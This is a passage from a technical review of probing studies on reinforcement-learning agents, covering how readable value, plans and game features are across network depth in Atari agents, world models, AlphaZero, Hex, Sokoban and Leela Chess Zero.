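| Encoder | 3 convolutional layers, 1 linear layer | 4 convolutional layers | ConvNeXt (tiny version) |
| Pretraining | Reward, on similar tasks | Reward, on an easier task | ImageNet labels |
| Between encoder and value estimate | Linear head | Normalization and a small nonlinear network | Two recurrent layers, then a linear head |
| Numbers kept by PCA | 50 | 50 | 600 |
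| Result for the pretrained encoder | No further improvement after Conv3 | No further improvement after Conv2 | Lowest error at Conv8 (Gibson) and Conv7 (Matterport3D) |

### Value error falls with depth in the small encoders

On MSR Jump and Walker, the error tended to fall with depth in both the frozen and the finetuned encoder, and both had much lower error than the random one. Their errors were nearly equal in the early layers, but in later layers the frozen encoder stopped improving while the finetuned one continued to improve. They diverged after Conv3 on MSR Jump (75% relative depth) and after Conv2 on Walker (50%). They also diverged after Conv2 on Cartpole and Hopper, although the difference on Cartpole was minimal.

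Similarly, when Odonnat and colleagues finetuned a vision transformer on new image classes, the late layers became better for the new target once the loss depended on it. The early layers of the small encoders apparently compute features that serve the old and the new task equally well, and the late layers adapt these features to one of them.

A linear value head can't fully explain the downward trend. On MSR Jump the head is linear, so training favours linearly readable value at the last layer. But the trend was also downward on DeepMind Control, where a small nonlinear network between the encoder and the action-value estimate could extract value from a form that a linear probe can't read. The training method may help explain the trend there, because only the loss for predicting action values, not the policy's loss, updates the encoder.

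However, with only four layers, the depth curve can show that value is generally easier to read from the later layers of these encoders, but not whether it is easiest to read at the last layer or shortly before it.

### The intermediate peak on Habitat is hard to interpret

In the ImageNet-pretrained ConvNeXt, the overall downward trend in error was weaker, and the error was lowest at an intermediate layer. Habitat differs from the other testbeds in architecture, pretraining and task, so the evidence can't show that value is easiest to read at intermediate layers in deep encoders and at late layers in shallow ones.

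The pretraining alone could account for the result. ConvNeXt learned to recognize object categories, and nothing in that training favors last layers that keep the size or distance of a wall easy to read. The classifiers in the previous section also did best at intermediate layers when probed on unfamiliar images.

Arnold and Sha took the action values from a navigation agent supplied with Habitat's software. That agent had its own encoder, so the values aren't those of an agent built on ConvNeXt.

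The camera image also leaves out much of what determines value in this task. An agent close to its goal will usually arrive sooner than a distant one, but the goal's location comes from GPS and compass readings, which the probe did not receive. A probe on ConvNeXt can detect a wall or an open doorway in front of the agent, and perhaps estimate the rest from the type of room. The missing information limits how well value can be read from any layer and tends to flatten the curve, so the position of the minimum depends more on small differences.

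Arnold and Sha tried the same ConvNeXt on the three DeepMind Control robots, where agents learned far more slowly with it than with the small pretrained encoder. They reported no value curve for it there, which would have allowed a comparison of the two encoders on the same task. Training ConvNeXt by reward and then probing it again would help separate the effects of architecture from those of pretraining.

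### Two accounts of the action values

The paper's main text and appendix differ on how Arnold and Sha obtained the probe's target. According to the main text, they trained an action-value function by temporal-difference learning, the method outlined in the first section. According to the appendix, they summed the discounted rewards that followed each recorded state-action pair, fitted a neural network with 64 hidden units to these returns, and used the network's outputs as the target.

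Both methods would estimate the same thing with unlimited data, but with 10,000 pairs they make different errors. A recorded return is noisy because it reflects one course of events instead of the average over all of them, and it misses any reward that arrives after the recording stops. This loss can be large near the end of a recording, since with the discount factor of 0.99 used on MSR Jump and Habitat, a reward 100 steps later is still weighted by 0.37. Temporal-difference learning fills the gap with its own estimate of later rewards, which may be wrong. But all layers and encoders in a comparison share the same target, so either kind of error should mostly raise the curves without changing their shape.

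A more important omission is that neither account specifies what the action-value function received as its description of the state. If it received raw pixels, the target has no built-in connection to any encoder. If it received features from the finetuned encoder, which would be the convenient choice for such a small network, the target is a function of those features. The finetuned encoder's last layer would then have an advantage over the frozen encoder's that is unrelated to value, and the gap between the two curves at late layers would be partly an artefact.

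The paper also doesn't mention scoring the probes on held-out data. With 50 inputs this is a minor problem, since a regression on 50 useless features would explain only about 0.5% of the variance in 10,000 independent points by chance. With the 600 inputs used on Habitat, the figure is about 6%. Successive steps of an episode are very similar, so the 10,000 pairs aren't independent, and the true figures are probably higher.

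### The probe mostly measures state value

Arnold and Sha intended the probe to measure how relevant each layer is to choosing an action. The regression they describe takes this form:

ŷ = wᵀz + uᵀa + b

Here z is the reduced activation, a is a vector that encodes the action, w and u are weights, and b is a constant. To see which of two actions the probe rates higher in a given state, subtract one prediction from the other:

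ŷ(s, a) − ŷ(s, a′) = uᵀ(a − a′)

The activation has disappeared. Whatever the state, the probe predicts the same difference between the two actions, so it always ranks them in the same order. To let the ranking depend on the state, the regression would need an interaction term, in which activations and actions multiply each other:

ŷ = wᵀz + uᵀa + aᵀMz + b

where M is a matrix of further weights. Fitting a separate regression for each action would have the same effect. The paper mentions neither.

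In MSR Jump, the agent is either at the jumping point or not, and it either jumps or moves right. Suppose that the correct action is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and that all four combinations are equally common. Without an interaction term between position and action, the best prediction is 0.5 for every combination, and R² is 0. This is the earlier problem of the two signs and their product, with the action as one of the signs. The probe's score would not improve even if a layer represented the distance to the obstacle perfectly.

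In practice the four combinations are not equally common. The pairs came from a trained agent, which rarely chooses the wrong action. For an agent that always takes the action its policy prefers, the action value of that action is simply the value of the state:

Q(s, π(s)) = V(s)

where π(s) is the preferred action. The recorded action values are thus close to state values, and the curves are best understood as depth curves for the value of the state under the agent's own policy. That is still a reward-relevant quantity, and it is the one this section's question is about. But the curves can't show where an encoder makes the comparison between actions readable.

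State value can also be much simpler than the decision the agent has to make. In MSR Jump, the highest possible total reward is 81 and the screen is 84 pixels wide, which suggests that the agent is rewarded mostly for progress to the right. If so, the value of a state for an agent that never hits the obstacle depends almost entirely on how far the block still has to go. A probe could then read this value from a layer that represents the block's position but not the obstacle.

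### Freezing layers connects the curve to learning

After the probes, Arnold and Sha ran an experiment on the agents. They froze the pretrained encoder up to a chosen layer, finetuned everything after it on the new task, and repeated this for each layer. They scored each agent by the area under its reward curve, which depends on both how quickly it learns and its final reward.

On MSR Jump, freezing the encoder up to Conv3 did no harm, but freezing the linear layer as well made learning worse. On Walker, freezing Conv3 and Conv4 lowered performance. Freezing only Conv1 also lowered it, because the agent took longer to relearn what Conv2 already provided. Freezing up to Conv2 gave the best results on Walker, Cartpole and Hopper. In all four tasks, the layers that could stay frozen were those whose value error had matched the finetuned encoder's.

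This gives the curves some practical meaning. A probe can find value in a layer by exploiting a feature that is irrelevant to the agent, but we would not expect such a probe's results to predict which layers need retraining. The match is also fairly specific on Walker, where freezing too few layers and freezing too many both hurt performance.

It is weaker evidence that the late layers need retraining because of value. Layers near the end of a network usually adapt most to a new task, and freezing more layers leaves fewer weights to adapt, so some loss from freezing the late layers is likely even if value plays no part. The prediction also had few chances to fail, because there were only four tasks, all with four-layer encoders, and three had the same best cut. A curve for another target, such as the robot's posture, might have predicted the same cuts, but Arnold and Sha did not compare several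 targets in this way.

On Habitat, they used the probe to choose the layer up to which the encoder was frozen, which was Conv8 for Gibson scenes and Conv7 for Matterport3D scenes. Agents with these partially frozen encoders learned faster and reached higher rewards than agents with fully frozen or fully finetuned ones. Full finetuning was a weak baseline because the hyperparameter search had chosen a learning rate so small that the encoder barely changed. The gain shows that partial freezing can help on Habitat, but without results for other layers, we can't tell whether the layer with the lowest value error is the best place to stop freezing.

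### Readable information can still be hard to learn from

On MSR Jump, linear probes on the frozen encoder's output predicted the best action with 100% accuracy and the distance to the obstacle with a mean squared error of 0.94 square pixels. After finetuning, the figures were 100% and 0.79. Yet agents that learned with the frozen encoder did worse than agents that trained the whole network from random weights. A linear policy head could in principle have picked the right action from the frozen features, but reinforcement learning failed to find such a head efficiently.

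Arnold and Sha found a likely reason in how the encoder arranges states. For each state, they took its five nearest neighbours in the encoder's output and checked how many had the same correct action as that state. The share was 98.75% with the finetuned encoder, 91.41% with the frozen one and 82.98% with a random one. States where the agent should jump therefore lie closer to states where it should not when the encoder is frozen than when it is finetuned. A supervised probe can find a narrow boundary between these states because it is given the correct action for every example, but an agent has to learn the boundary from rewards, which are much noisier.

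On nine Atari games, *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning* compared many encoders pretrained without rewards. The more accurately a linear probe predicted reward from an encoder's output, the better an agent later learned with that encoder (p < 0.001 for the correlation). Typical reward probes scored between 53 and 68 out of 100, which left plenty of room for encoders to differ. The MSR Jump result is compatible with this finding because the action probe there had already reached its ceiling, where a probe can't detect differences that still matter for learning. Arnold and Sha give the same reason for choosing action values over action accuracy in their layer-by-layer probes.

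### Strong Atari players with poor probe scores

In a small side experiment, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, found that the last layer of a good agent did not reveal the state of the game. This suggests that training by reward does not make late layers better at everything an agent needs. They trained agents on 22 Atari games with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method that trains a policy and a value estimate together. They then fitted linear classifiers to the 256 numbers in the encoder's last layer to predict variables in the game's memory, such as the positions of objects, the score and the number of lives.

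The probes' F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalize both missed cases and false alarms, averaged 0.27 on the trained agents' features and 0.38 on features from the same encoder with random weights. Always guessing the most common answer gave 0.11. The trained agent's features scored higher than the random encoder's in only one game, Tennis, and tied in Asteroids. In Pong they scored 0.09, although the agent won with the maximum score of 21.

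The encoder did much better, reaching 0.78 on the same data, when Anand and colleagues trained it directly on the labels. Training by reward apparently made most variables harder to read than they were in an untrained network, at least at the last layer.

This is consistent with a late peak for value. The policy and value heads are linear in these agents, so the last layer only has to make the policy and the value readable, and it can discard or entangle everything else. The clearest example is Montezuma's Revenge, where the random encoder scored 0.68 and the trained one 0.07. The agent never earned any reward in that game, so the correct value under its policy was close to zero in every state. A layer can support that prediction without distinguishing between states.

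The scoring was also strict. Each variable is a byte with 256 possible values, and the probe has to predict the exact value. A player of Pong may only need to know whether the ball is above or below the paddle, and features that encode this well would still score badly on the ball's exact coordinates. Anand and colleagues call the results preliminary. They probed only one layer, so we don't know whether the positions were easier to read earlier in the network.

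### Cheese in a maze

Probe accuracy has been measured across more layers in an agent trained to steer a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese, for features on which reward depends. The agent's network has three convolutional blocks, followed by a fully connected layer and the heads. Linear probes detected almost perfectly whether there was any cheese at nearly every depth, and accuracy dropped to 90% only at the policy head. The high accuracy is unsurprising, because a probe can detect cheese in the input by adding up cheese-coloured pixels.

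The distance between mouse and cheese is a harder target for a linear probe because it depends on the combination of two positions. Probes for it did poorly in the first block. At the start of the second block, probes with access to 10,000 activations reached an R² of 0.98. Probes did best overall at the start of the third block, where even a single activation carried a good deal of information. Their score dropped sharply at the policy head.

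Distance to the cheese was easiest to read in the third block, but adding cheese to the maze changed the activations most in the fully connected layer just before the action and value heads. The change was large when the mouse was next to the cheese and faded once it was about four squares away diagonally. That layer can respond strongly to nearby cheese and still give a poor linear reading of distance, because its response hardly varies once the cheese is far away.

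These results come from informal experiments on a single agent. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner, but the probes used mazes with no walls and cheese placed anywhere. Nobody fitted a probe for value itself, so the idea that the fully connected layer represents the value of nearby cheese remains a guess.

### A search for value that found the ball

Probes normally need labels, and labels for value are hard to obtain. In *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues tried to train a probe without labels in two-player Pong. One player's gain is the other's loss, so a position worth v to one player should be worth −v to the opponent. They showed the network each position from both sides and trained the probe so that its two outputs would add up to zero. An extra term in the loss kept the probe from outputting zero every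 time.

In many layers, the probe tracked which side the ball was on or moving towards. Both features satisfy the constraint as well as value does, because a ball on one player's side is always on the other player's far side. The probe could not distinguish value from a more prominent feature that reverses in the same way.

Dumas and colleagues mainly studied an agent with separate networks for its policy and its value estimate. They had some success recovering value from the late layers of the value network, but in the policy network they could recover it only with supervised probes, using the value network's outputs as labels. The late-layer result is weak evidence that value is easiest to read late in the network trained to predict it, because they judged the probes by watching recordings and computed no score against actual returns. The agent's own value estimate was also poor, staying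 nearly even for most of a rally and changing mainly after the ball had passed a paddle.

Another risk is that the network's input alone may be enough to predict what a probe is looking for. This was the case for a toy agent in Craftax, a two-dimensional game of gathering, crafting and fighting. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million weights that received a symbolic description of its surroundings instead of pixels. Linear probes on its activations predicted what it would try to do next with high accuracy, but so did linear probes on the description alone. For instance, if the water meter was empty and a lake was nearby, the next goal was easy to guess without looking inside the network. The probes therefore gave no evidence that the agent represented goals, though it may still have represented them.

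### World models

Some agents learn a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, and use its predictions for planning or training. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, plotted depth curves for two such models on Breakout and Pong, probing for the positions of the ball and paddles and, in Breakout, the score. Reward in both games depends on where the ball and paddles are, though none of these targets is a value.

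The first model, IRIS, compresses each frame into 16 tokens and predicts the next tokens with a ten-layer transformer. Probes recovered the ball's horizontal position in Breakout almost equally well at every depth. R² was 0.83 in the part that produces the tokens and between 0.84 and 0.85 throughout the transformer. Layer 5 scored highest, but by too little to count as a meaningful peak.

The other model, DIAMOND, generates the next frame by gradually removing noise. It uses a U-Net, a network that shrinks an image in stages to a narrow bottleneck and then enlarges it again, with shortcuts between stages of equal size. For the same target, R² was negative in the early stages, 0.78 at the last stage before the bottleneck and 0.81 at the bottleneck. It then fell, to −0.27 at one later stage.

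Zhang attributes this shape to the shortcuts, which let visual detail bypass the bottleneck, so the bottleneck can represent the positions of objects. The shape may also come from the probes overfitting. A well-fitted linear probe should score about 0 when it can't predict the label. In this experiment, probes trained on shuffled labels scored about −0.5 and probes on a random network scored about −1.2, so they were fitting noise. Overfitting is probably worst where a stage outputs a large grid of numbers, as the outer stages of a U-Net do.

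Two further results suggest that the sharp peak in Breakout may come largely from the combination of layer size and fitting method. At the stage where the linear probe scored −0.27, a small nonlinear network recovered the ball's position with an R² of 0.91, so the information was still there. In Pong, the linear probe reached 0.95 at the same stage. Refitting the linear probe with stronger penalties, tuned separately for each layer, would show how much of the peak remains.

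We learn even less about depth from the score and the paddle position in Breakout. Linear probes can predict both from the raw pixels with R² above 0.998, so no layer could improve on that by much. Testing the input, as Zhang did, keeps researchers from crediting the network with information that was already easy to read from the pixels.

An agent can control well even when some relevant quantities are hard to read from its world model. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) studied the recent models DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM on three simple control tasks. It probed only the internal state that each model uses for prediction, so the results don't show how readability changes with depth. As a percentage of the error with shuffled labels, the errors of small nonlinear probes were 0% to 7% for positions and 3% to 22% for velocities. Velocity was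 much harder to recover from models trained from pixels than from models that received the true physical state.

Value often depends on velocity. An upright pole at rest has a higher value than an upright pole that is falling quickly, though the two may look the same in a single image. Yet DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 earned high rewards from pixels even though their predictions drifted, within a few steps, from what actually happened. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the policy and value networks may compensate for errors in the world model, or that training on reward allows task-specific shortcuts.

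They also built an artificial case in which they knew exactly what information was available. A planner controlled a cart and pole using the true simulator, but they scrambled the physical state with a reversible nonlinear function. Even before any noise was added, linear probes recovered the original state poorly, while nonlinear probes recovered it perfectly. As they added noise to the predictions, reward fell with prediction accuracy but had little relation to the linear probes' R².

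## Where is value readable in agents that play board games or plan?

In AlphaZero's chess network, a linear probe can recover a conventional engine's evaluation of the position fairly well by the middle of the torso. Mate threats become easier to read throughout the network, while the engine's score for material is easiest to read in the early layers and becomes harder to read after that.

Researchers have rarely probed every layer of a game-playing agent for the agent's own value estimate. They have mostly probed for outside evaluations, patterns on the board, or the agent's future moves. Future moves are relevant to value because a move's action value depends on what follows it.

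### Probing AlphaZero over depth and training time

McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero's chess network for a million steps, saved its weights at many points during training, and fitted probes to all 20 blocks of each saved network. The probes predicted the terms of Stockfish 8's evaluation function and 116 features that the team defined, such as forks, pins and details of pawn structure. A penalty on large weights made each probe use only a small fraction of a block's 16,384 numbers.

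Each target has a score for every block at every training step. The scores across blocks at one training step form a depth curve, and the scores across training steps at one block show when the target became readable there. The positions came from human games and stayed the same throughout training. Positions from AlphaZero's own games would have changed as its play improved, so a score could have risen just because later positions were easier to evaluate.

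McGrath and colleagues used two controls. They fitted the same kind of probe to the network's input, and they replaced the target with a random number for each position. The second control is weak because no probe can predict such numbers on held-out positions. It could expose a leak between the fitting and test data, but not a probe that works out the target by itself.

The earliest checkpoints are a more useful baseline because their weights are still close to random. R² for Stockfish's total score was very low at those checkpoints, so random blocks don't make the score readable, unlike the random layers that helped with handwritten digits. A second training run gave very similar plots.

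### One network, several curves

The network and the source of the positions are the same for every target, so the contrasts below come mainly from the targets themselves.

| Target | Depth curve in the trained network |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's total score | R² above 0.75 after 10 blocks |
| Check, or a possible capture of the queen | Rises over the early blocks |
| Mate threat: the opponent could checkmate next move | Rises throughout the network |
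| Stockfish's threats score | Peaks early, then drops sharply |
| Stockfish's material score | Peaks early, then drops sharply |
| Number of pieces one player has | High everywhere, including at the input |
| Number of pawns on the same colour as a bishop | Low everywhere |

R² for the total score began to rise substantially after 16,000 training steps and levelled off at 128,000. From 64,000 steps on, it exceeded 0.75 after 10 blocks.

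Pending queen captures, described in the first section, are one reason R² stays below 1 for this target. The difference in scale may be another. AlphaZero's value estimate runs from −1 to 1, while Stockfish's score keeps growing as one side's advantage grows. A one-queen lead and a two-queen lead both usually mean a win, so AlphaZero's value estimates for them are nearly the same, but their Stockfish scores are very different.

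The early rise for checks and queen captures occurs because AlphaZero's convolutions combine each square only with its immediate neighbours. Each block has two convolutions, so information can travel two squares per block and takes about four blocks to get from a bishop in one corner to a queen in the opposite corner. McGrath and colleagues note that only short-range captures are readable in early blocks, and longer ones become readable later.

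A mate threat is harder to detect, because the opponent needs a move that gives check and leaves the king no escape, which depends on several pieces at once. McGrath and colleagues take the steady rise as evidence that the network looks at least one move ahead without help from the tree search. They also warn that a probe may detect only a feature that usually accompanies its target, as happened with the ball in Pong. For a mate threat, that feature could be an exposed king.

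### Why the material score fades

The late drop in the material score appeared after about 100,000 training steps, when the network was already well trained. It is surprising because material matters a great deal to AlphaZero's value estimate. McGrath and colleagues showed this by predicting the output v of the value head from six Stockfish scores:

v̂ = tanh(wᵀc + b)

Here c contains the scores for material, imbalance, king safety, mobility, space and threats, and tanh maps the result to between −1 and 1. The researchers refitted the weights w at each checkpoint. Material began to contribute at 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at 32,000. Imbalance, Stockfish's adjustment for the combination of pieces each side has, contributed almost nothing. It also became harder to read in later blocks at every stage of training, which makes sense if the value head makes little use of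 it.

For material, a possible explanation is that late blocks merge it into an overall valuation. Suppose value is the sum of a material score m and a king-safety score k, which are independent and have equal variance. If a late layer keeps only the sum, value is perfectly readable from it, but the best linear prediction of m is half the sum, with an R² of only 0.5, as for a single sign in the first section's worked example.

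AlphaZero may also value material differently from Stockfish. When McGrath and colleagues predicted the value head's output from piece counts alone, the weights settled near the textbook piece values after 128,000 steps, which suggests that the two systems give each piece a broadly similar value. But Stockfish's material score also includes adjustments that depend on the position, and AlphaZero may weigh these differently. The information could also still be present in a nonlinear form, or spread over more numbers than a sparse probe can use.

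Further probing could help distinguish these explanations. If late blocks have merged material with king safety, the probe's errors should depend on king safety. In the example, it would overestimate material whenever the king was unusually safe. If late blocks still encode the material score but in a different form, a nonlinear probe should recover it.

The threats score raises the same problem. It combines various threats according to the weight Stockfish gives each one. Probes for specific threats, such as a queen capture, did well, so the network apparently represents at least some of these threats. Stockfish's weighting may explain the poor result for the combined score.

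A simpler measure of material shows how much the penalty on a probe's weights can affect its accuracy curve. Each player's piece count was easy to read everywhere, but the difference between the two counts became readable only after training, and was easier to read in later blocks. Without the penalty, the difference would be readable wherever both counts were, because subtracting one accurate linear probe from another gives an accurate linear probe for the difference. But a probe for the difference needs about twice as many input weights as a probe for a single count, and the difference varies less because the two sides usually lose pieces at a similar rate. The added penalty can therefore exceed the improvement in fit. McGrath and colleagues conclude that later blocks encode the difference more compactly.

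### Short-term and long-term patterns in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns filling cells on a board of hexagons, and the first to connect their two opposite edges wins. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) probed agents trained with AlphaZero's method on a 9 by 9 board. Their main agent has eight layers of 512 units. Its first layer multiplies a flattened list of the board's cells by a weight matrix, so the network had to learn from play which cells are neighbours.

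Lovering and colleagues probed for nine patterns that Hex players learn. The simplest is the bridge, two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of those cells, the player can fill the other to connect the pieces. The researchers generated about 2,500 boards per pattern. They varied the pattern's position, added random enemy pieces, and made negative examples by scattering the pattern's pieces. They then tested whether a linear probe could detect the pattern from one layer's activation.

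Each pattern has two versions. In the short-term version, chains of pieces connect the pattern to the edges of the board, so using it is enough to win. In the long-term version, the pattern stands alone and can help only later.

As a control, Lovering and colleagues moved every cell of the board to a new place by a fixed random rule, ran the shuffled boards through the network, and fitted new probes to the same labels. A shuffled board holds the same information as the original but makes no sense as a Hex position. A probe that worked out the patterns itself, without relying on the network's processing, should do equally well on both. The researchers subtracted the control's accuracy from the real probe's and called the result selectivity. It was high for most short-term patterns and slightly lower for long-term ones. This control is more demanding than random numbers because a probe can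 succeed at it.

In the fully trained agent, long-term patterns were easiest to read in the middle layers and short-term patterns in the final ones. Networks with two and four layers showed the same tendency. Lovering and colleagues suggest that short-term patterns may need information from more of the board, and therefore more layers, or that they appear close to the output because they directly affect the next move.

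The way the boards were built suggests another reason. If a pattern connected to both edges guarantees a win, then a probe that detects it is nearly a probe for value, and its accuracy should peak in the late layers of an agent with a value head. An isolated bridge is much weaker evidence of who will win.

The published summary reports how often each layer scored best across the patterns, but not by how much. With about 500 test boards per pattern, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so neighbouring layers could easily be ranked in the wrong order. The difference between middle and final layers is more reliable because it recurs across patterns and networks.

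In Hex, a dead cell is an empty cell that can't affect the outcome whichever player fills it, so playing there wastes a move. Probes were less accurate for dead cells than for the useful patterns, and the trained agent still played wasted moves in 25% of the dead-cell tests. AlphaZero is trained on Hex without a discount factor, so a win in ten moves is worth as much as a win in one, and a wasted move doesn't change the value once the game is safely won.

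Lovering and colleagues saw a similar split in AlphaZero's chess plots, where check is readable late and material imbalance early. They grouped the chess targets informally after the fact and put Stockfish's total score with the long-term ones. The total score is an evaluation of the whole position, so it fits that group less well than material imbalance does.

### A Sokoban agent with two kinds of depth

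In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so good play requires planning. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned the game without a built-in planner or an explicit model of the environment.

This agent has three stacked layers. Each layer's memory is an 8 by 8 grid that matches the board, with 32 numbers per square. The agent runs the whole stack three times before every move, and Bush and colleagues call each run a tick. Each layer's memory carries over between ticks and between moves, so an activation has a position in time as well as in the stack.

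For every square, they probed for the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each target has five possible answers, the four directions and "never". Like value, these targets depend on the agent's policy, and researchers can label them only after watching the rest of the episode.

Each of the main probes had just 160 weights and read only the 32 numbers stored at the square in question. Bush and colleagues fitted them on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. Because the answer for most squares is "never", they scored the probes with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five answers.

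The probes did far better than the same kind of probe on the raw board. Adding the eight surrounding squares barely helped, so the agent stores its plan for a square mostly at that square. Performance hardly differed between layers, except that layer 2 was slightly better than layer 1.

A flat curve is less surprising here than it would be in an ordinary network. Bush and colleagues probed each layer after the third tick. By then even the first layer had updated its memory three times for the current move, and during all earlier moves, so comparing layers at that point leaves out most of the computation.

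Comparing the probes over time was more informative than comparing them across layers. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' F1 scores improved over those ticks in all three layers. Maps of the probe outputs showed routes growing forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and sometimes changing when a route was blocked. The agent also solves more puzzles with this extra time. Across checkpoints from the first 50 million training steps, the benefit from extra time correlated strongly with how well probes could read the plan, but both improve with training, so they would tend to correlate anyway.

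### Changing the Sokoban agent's plan

To test whether the agent acts on this information, Bush and colleagues edited its memory. They took the weight vector w that a probe had learned for one answer, for instance "never", and added it to the memory g at a chosen square:

g′ = g + w

This raises the probe's score for that answer by wᵀw. In 200 purpose-built levels, the edits were meant to make the agent take a long path to the boxes instead of its usual short one. In another 200, they were meant to make it push a box along a longer route. An edit succeeded only if the agent solved the level in the intended way. The table gives success rates in per cent for these edits and, for comparison, for edits with random vectors of similar size.

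| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe vectors | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's path, random vectors | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

Probe vectors worked much better than random ones at every layer. The random results varied widely, with standard deviations above 30 percentage points for the agent's path, but they did not come close to the probe vectors' success on that task. This difference is much stronger evidence that the agent uses the plan than the probe scores alone.

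Success at redirecting a box rose from 56.2% in layer 1 to 80.6% in layer 3, although the plan was about equally readable in both. Layer 3 may matter more because it is closest to the output. But Bush and colleagues added each probe's vector at its learned length, and a longer vector changes the activations more. A fair comparison would need edits that are equally large relative to each layer's normal activations.

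### Future moves in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine built on AlphaZero's method, but its recent networks are transformers, while AlphaZero's is convolutional. The version most researchers have studied has 15 layers and 109 million weights, and treats each of the 64 squares as a token. Its policy head scores a move using only the final activations of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on.

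Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, asked whether this network represents moves further ahead. They used about 22,500 puzzles that had a single winning line and that Leela solved but a weaker version did not. In each, the player moves, the opponent replies, and the player moves again. The target was the square where that third move lands.

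Their probe scores every square y on the board as a candidate:

score(y) = (U h_y)ᵀ (V h₁)

Here h_y is the activation at square y, h₁ is the activation at the landing square of the first move, and U and V are learned matrices. The scores then go through a softmax. The probe is not linear, because the formula multiplies two activations.

The probe's accuracy mostly rose with depth and peaked at 92% after layer 12, which is 80% or slightly more of the way through the network. The same probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights, so it was not solving the puzzles on its own. The 92% applies only to hard puzzles that Leela gets right. In most of these, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, typically to capture a sacrificed piece.

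Jenner and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the network's activations. For each puzzle, they ran a slightly altered position through the network and copied the activation of one square at one layer into the run on the original position. In the early layers, copying the altered square had the largest effect. The third move's landing square became important in the middle layers, and the first move's landing square had the largest effect in the late layers. At layer 10, replacing the activation of the third move's landing square lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the 61 less relevant squares averaged 0.55.

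One attention head in layer 12 appears to carry some of this information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Blocking only that connection lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) followed up this work on the same network and identified more heads involved in look-ahead. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) used a different method, which breaks the attention and feedforward parts into sparse features. It also found that the important representations converge, layer by layer, on the two squares of the chosen move, which are exactly the squares the policy head reads.

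### Correct moves that the last layer overrides

A late layer can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, made their main measurement with the logit lens, which applies the network's own output head to an earlier layer and so requires no new probe. In effect, they switched off the contributions of all later layers, kept the normalizations, and recorded which move the policy head preferred. They then had the resulting 16 policies play each other and gave them Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess strength.

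| Layers used | Relative depth | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (input only) | 0% | 351 |
| 1 | 7% | 609 |
| 6 | 40% | 993 |
| 11 | 73% | 1,082 |
| 13 | 87% | 1,356 |
| 14 | 93% | 1,670 |
| 15 (full network) | 100% | 2,268 |

Playing strength rose quickly in the early layers, stayed almost level in the middle layers, and then rose sharply. The last three layers account for 60% of the total gain. However, the policy head was trained on the last layer's activations, so the lens is biased towards that layer. A middle layer might hold the best move in a form that the head can't use.

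Even so, intermediate layers sometimes solved puzzles that the full network got wrong. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 such "forgotten" puzzles. The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and the network replaced the correct move with a quiet one in 68.3%. The probe for the third move still reached up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles, and the interventions on future squares still had the usual pattern of effects. The network had apparently computed the winning line even though it did not play it.

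Sandmann and colleagues found that, in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move the agent chose. The value and policy heads share one torso, so an agent can evaluate the outcome of a move correctly and still assign that move too low a probability. The comparison somewhat favors the value head, though, because it evaluates the board after the move, while the policy head only has the board before it.

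To find out what the late layers were doing, Sandmann and colleagues measured which Stockfish scores each layer's policy tended to increase:

Δc = Σ π(m) × (c(after m) − c(now))

The sum is over all legal moves m, where π(m) is the probability the layer's policy gives to m and c is a Stockfish score such as king safety. In early and middle layers, the policy favoured moves that made threats and attacked the opposing king. In late layers, it shifted towards moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

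They then pushed the activations after layer 13 away from concern about the opponent's threats. This edit raised the share of puzzles solved in a general set of 10,000 from 88.6% to 92.4% and recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Random pushes helped much less. The edit also made the network fail 129 puzzles that it had previously solved. Puzzles reward sacrifices far more often than ordinary games do, so a preference for safety may be sensible in most positions.

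### Comparing Leela with AlphaZero

At half depth, a probe on AlphaZero, a convolutional network, recovers more than three quarters of the variance in Stockfish's evaluation, while the policy read from the middle of Leela, a transformer, plays at a beginner's level. The two studies used different methods and measured different things, so these results don't show that value becomes readable earlier in convolutional networks than in transformers. McGrath and colleagues fitted a new probe at each block to predict how good the position was. Sandmann and colleagues used a fixed head to read out the best move, which can depend on small differences between positions that a general evaluation would miss.

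The AlphaZero and Leela results for Stockfish's threats score look similar, but they aren't comparable either. In AlphaZero the score becomes harder to read in late blocks, while in Leela the late layers' policies do less to create threats. A network can represent a threat clearly and still prefer a safer move, so a change in preference is weak evidence of a change in readability.

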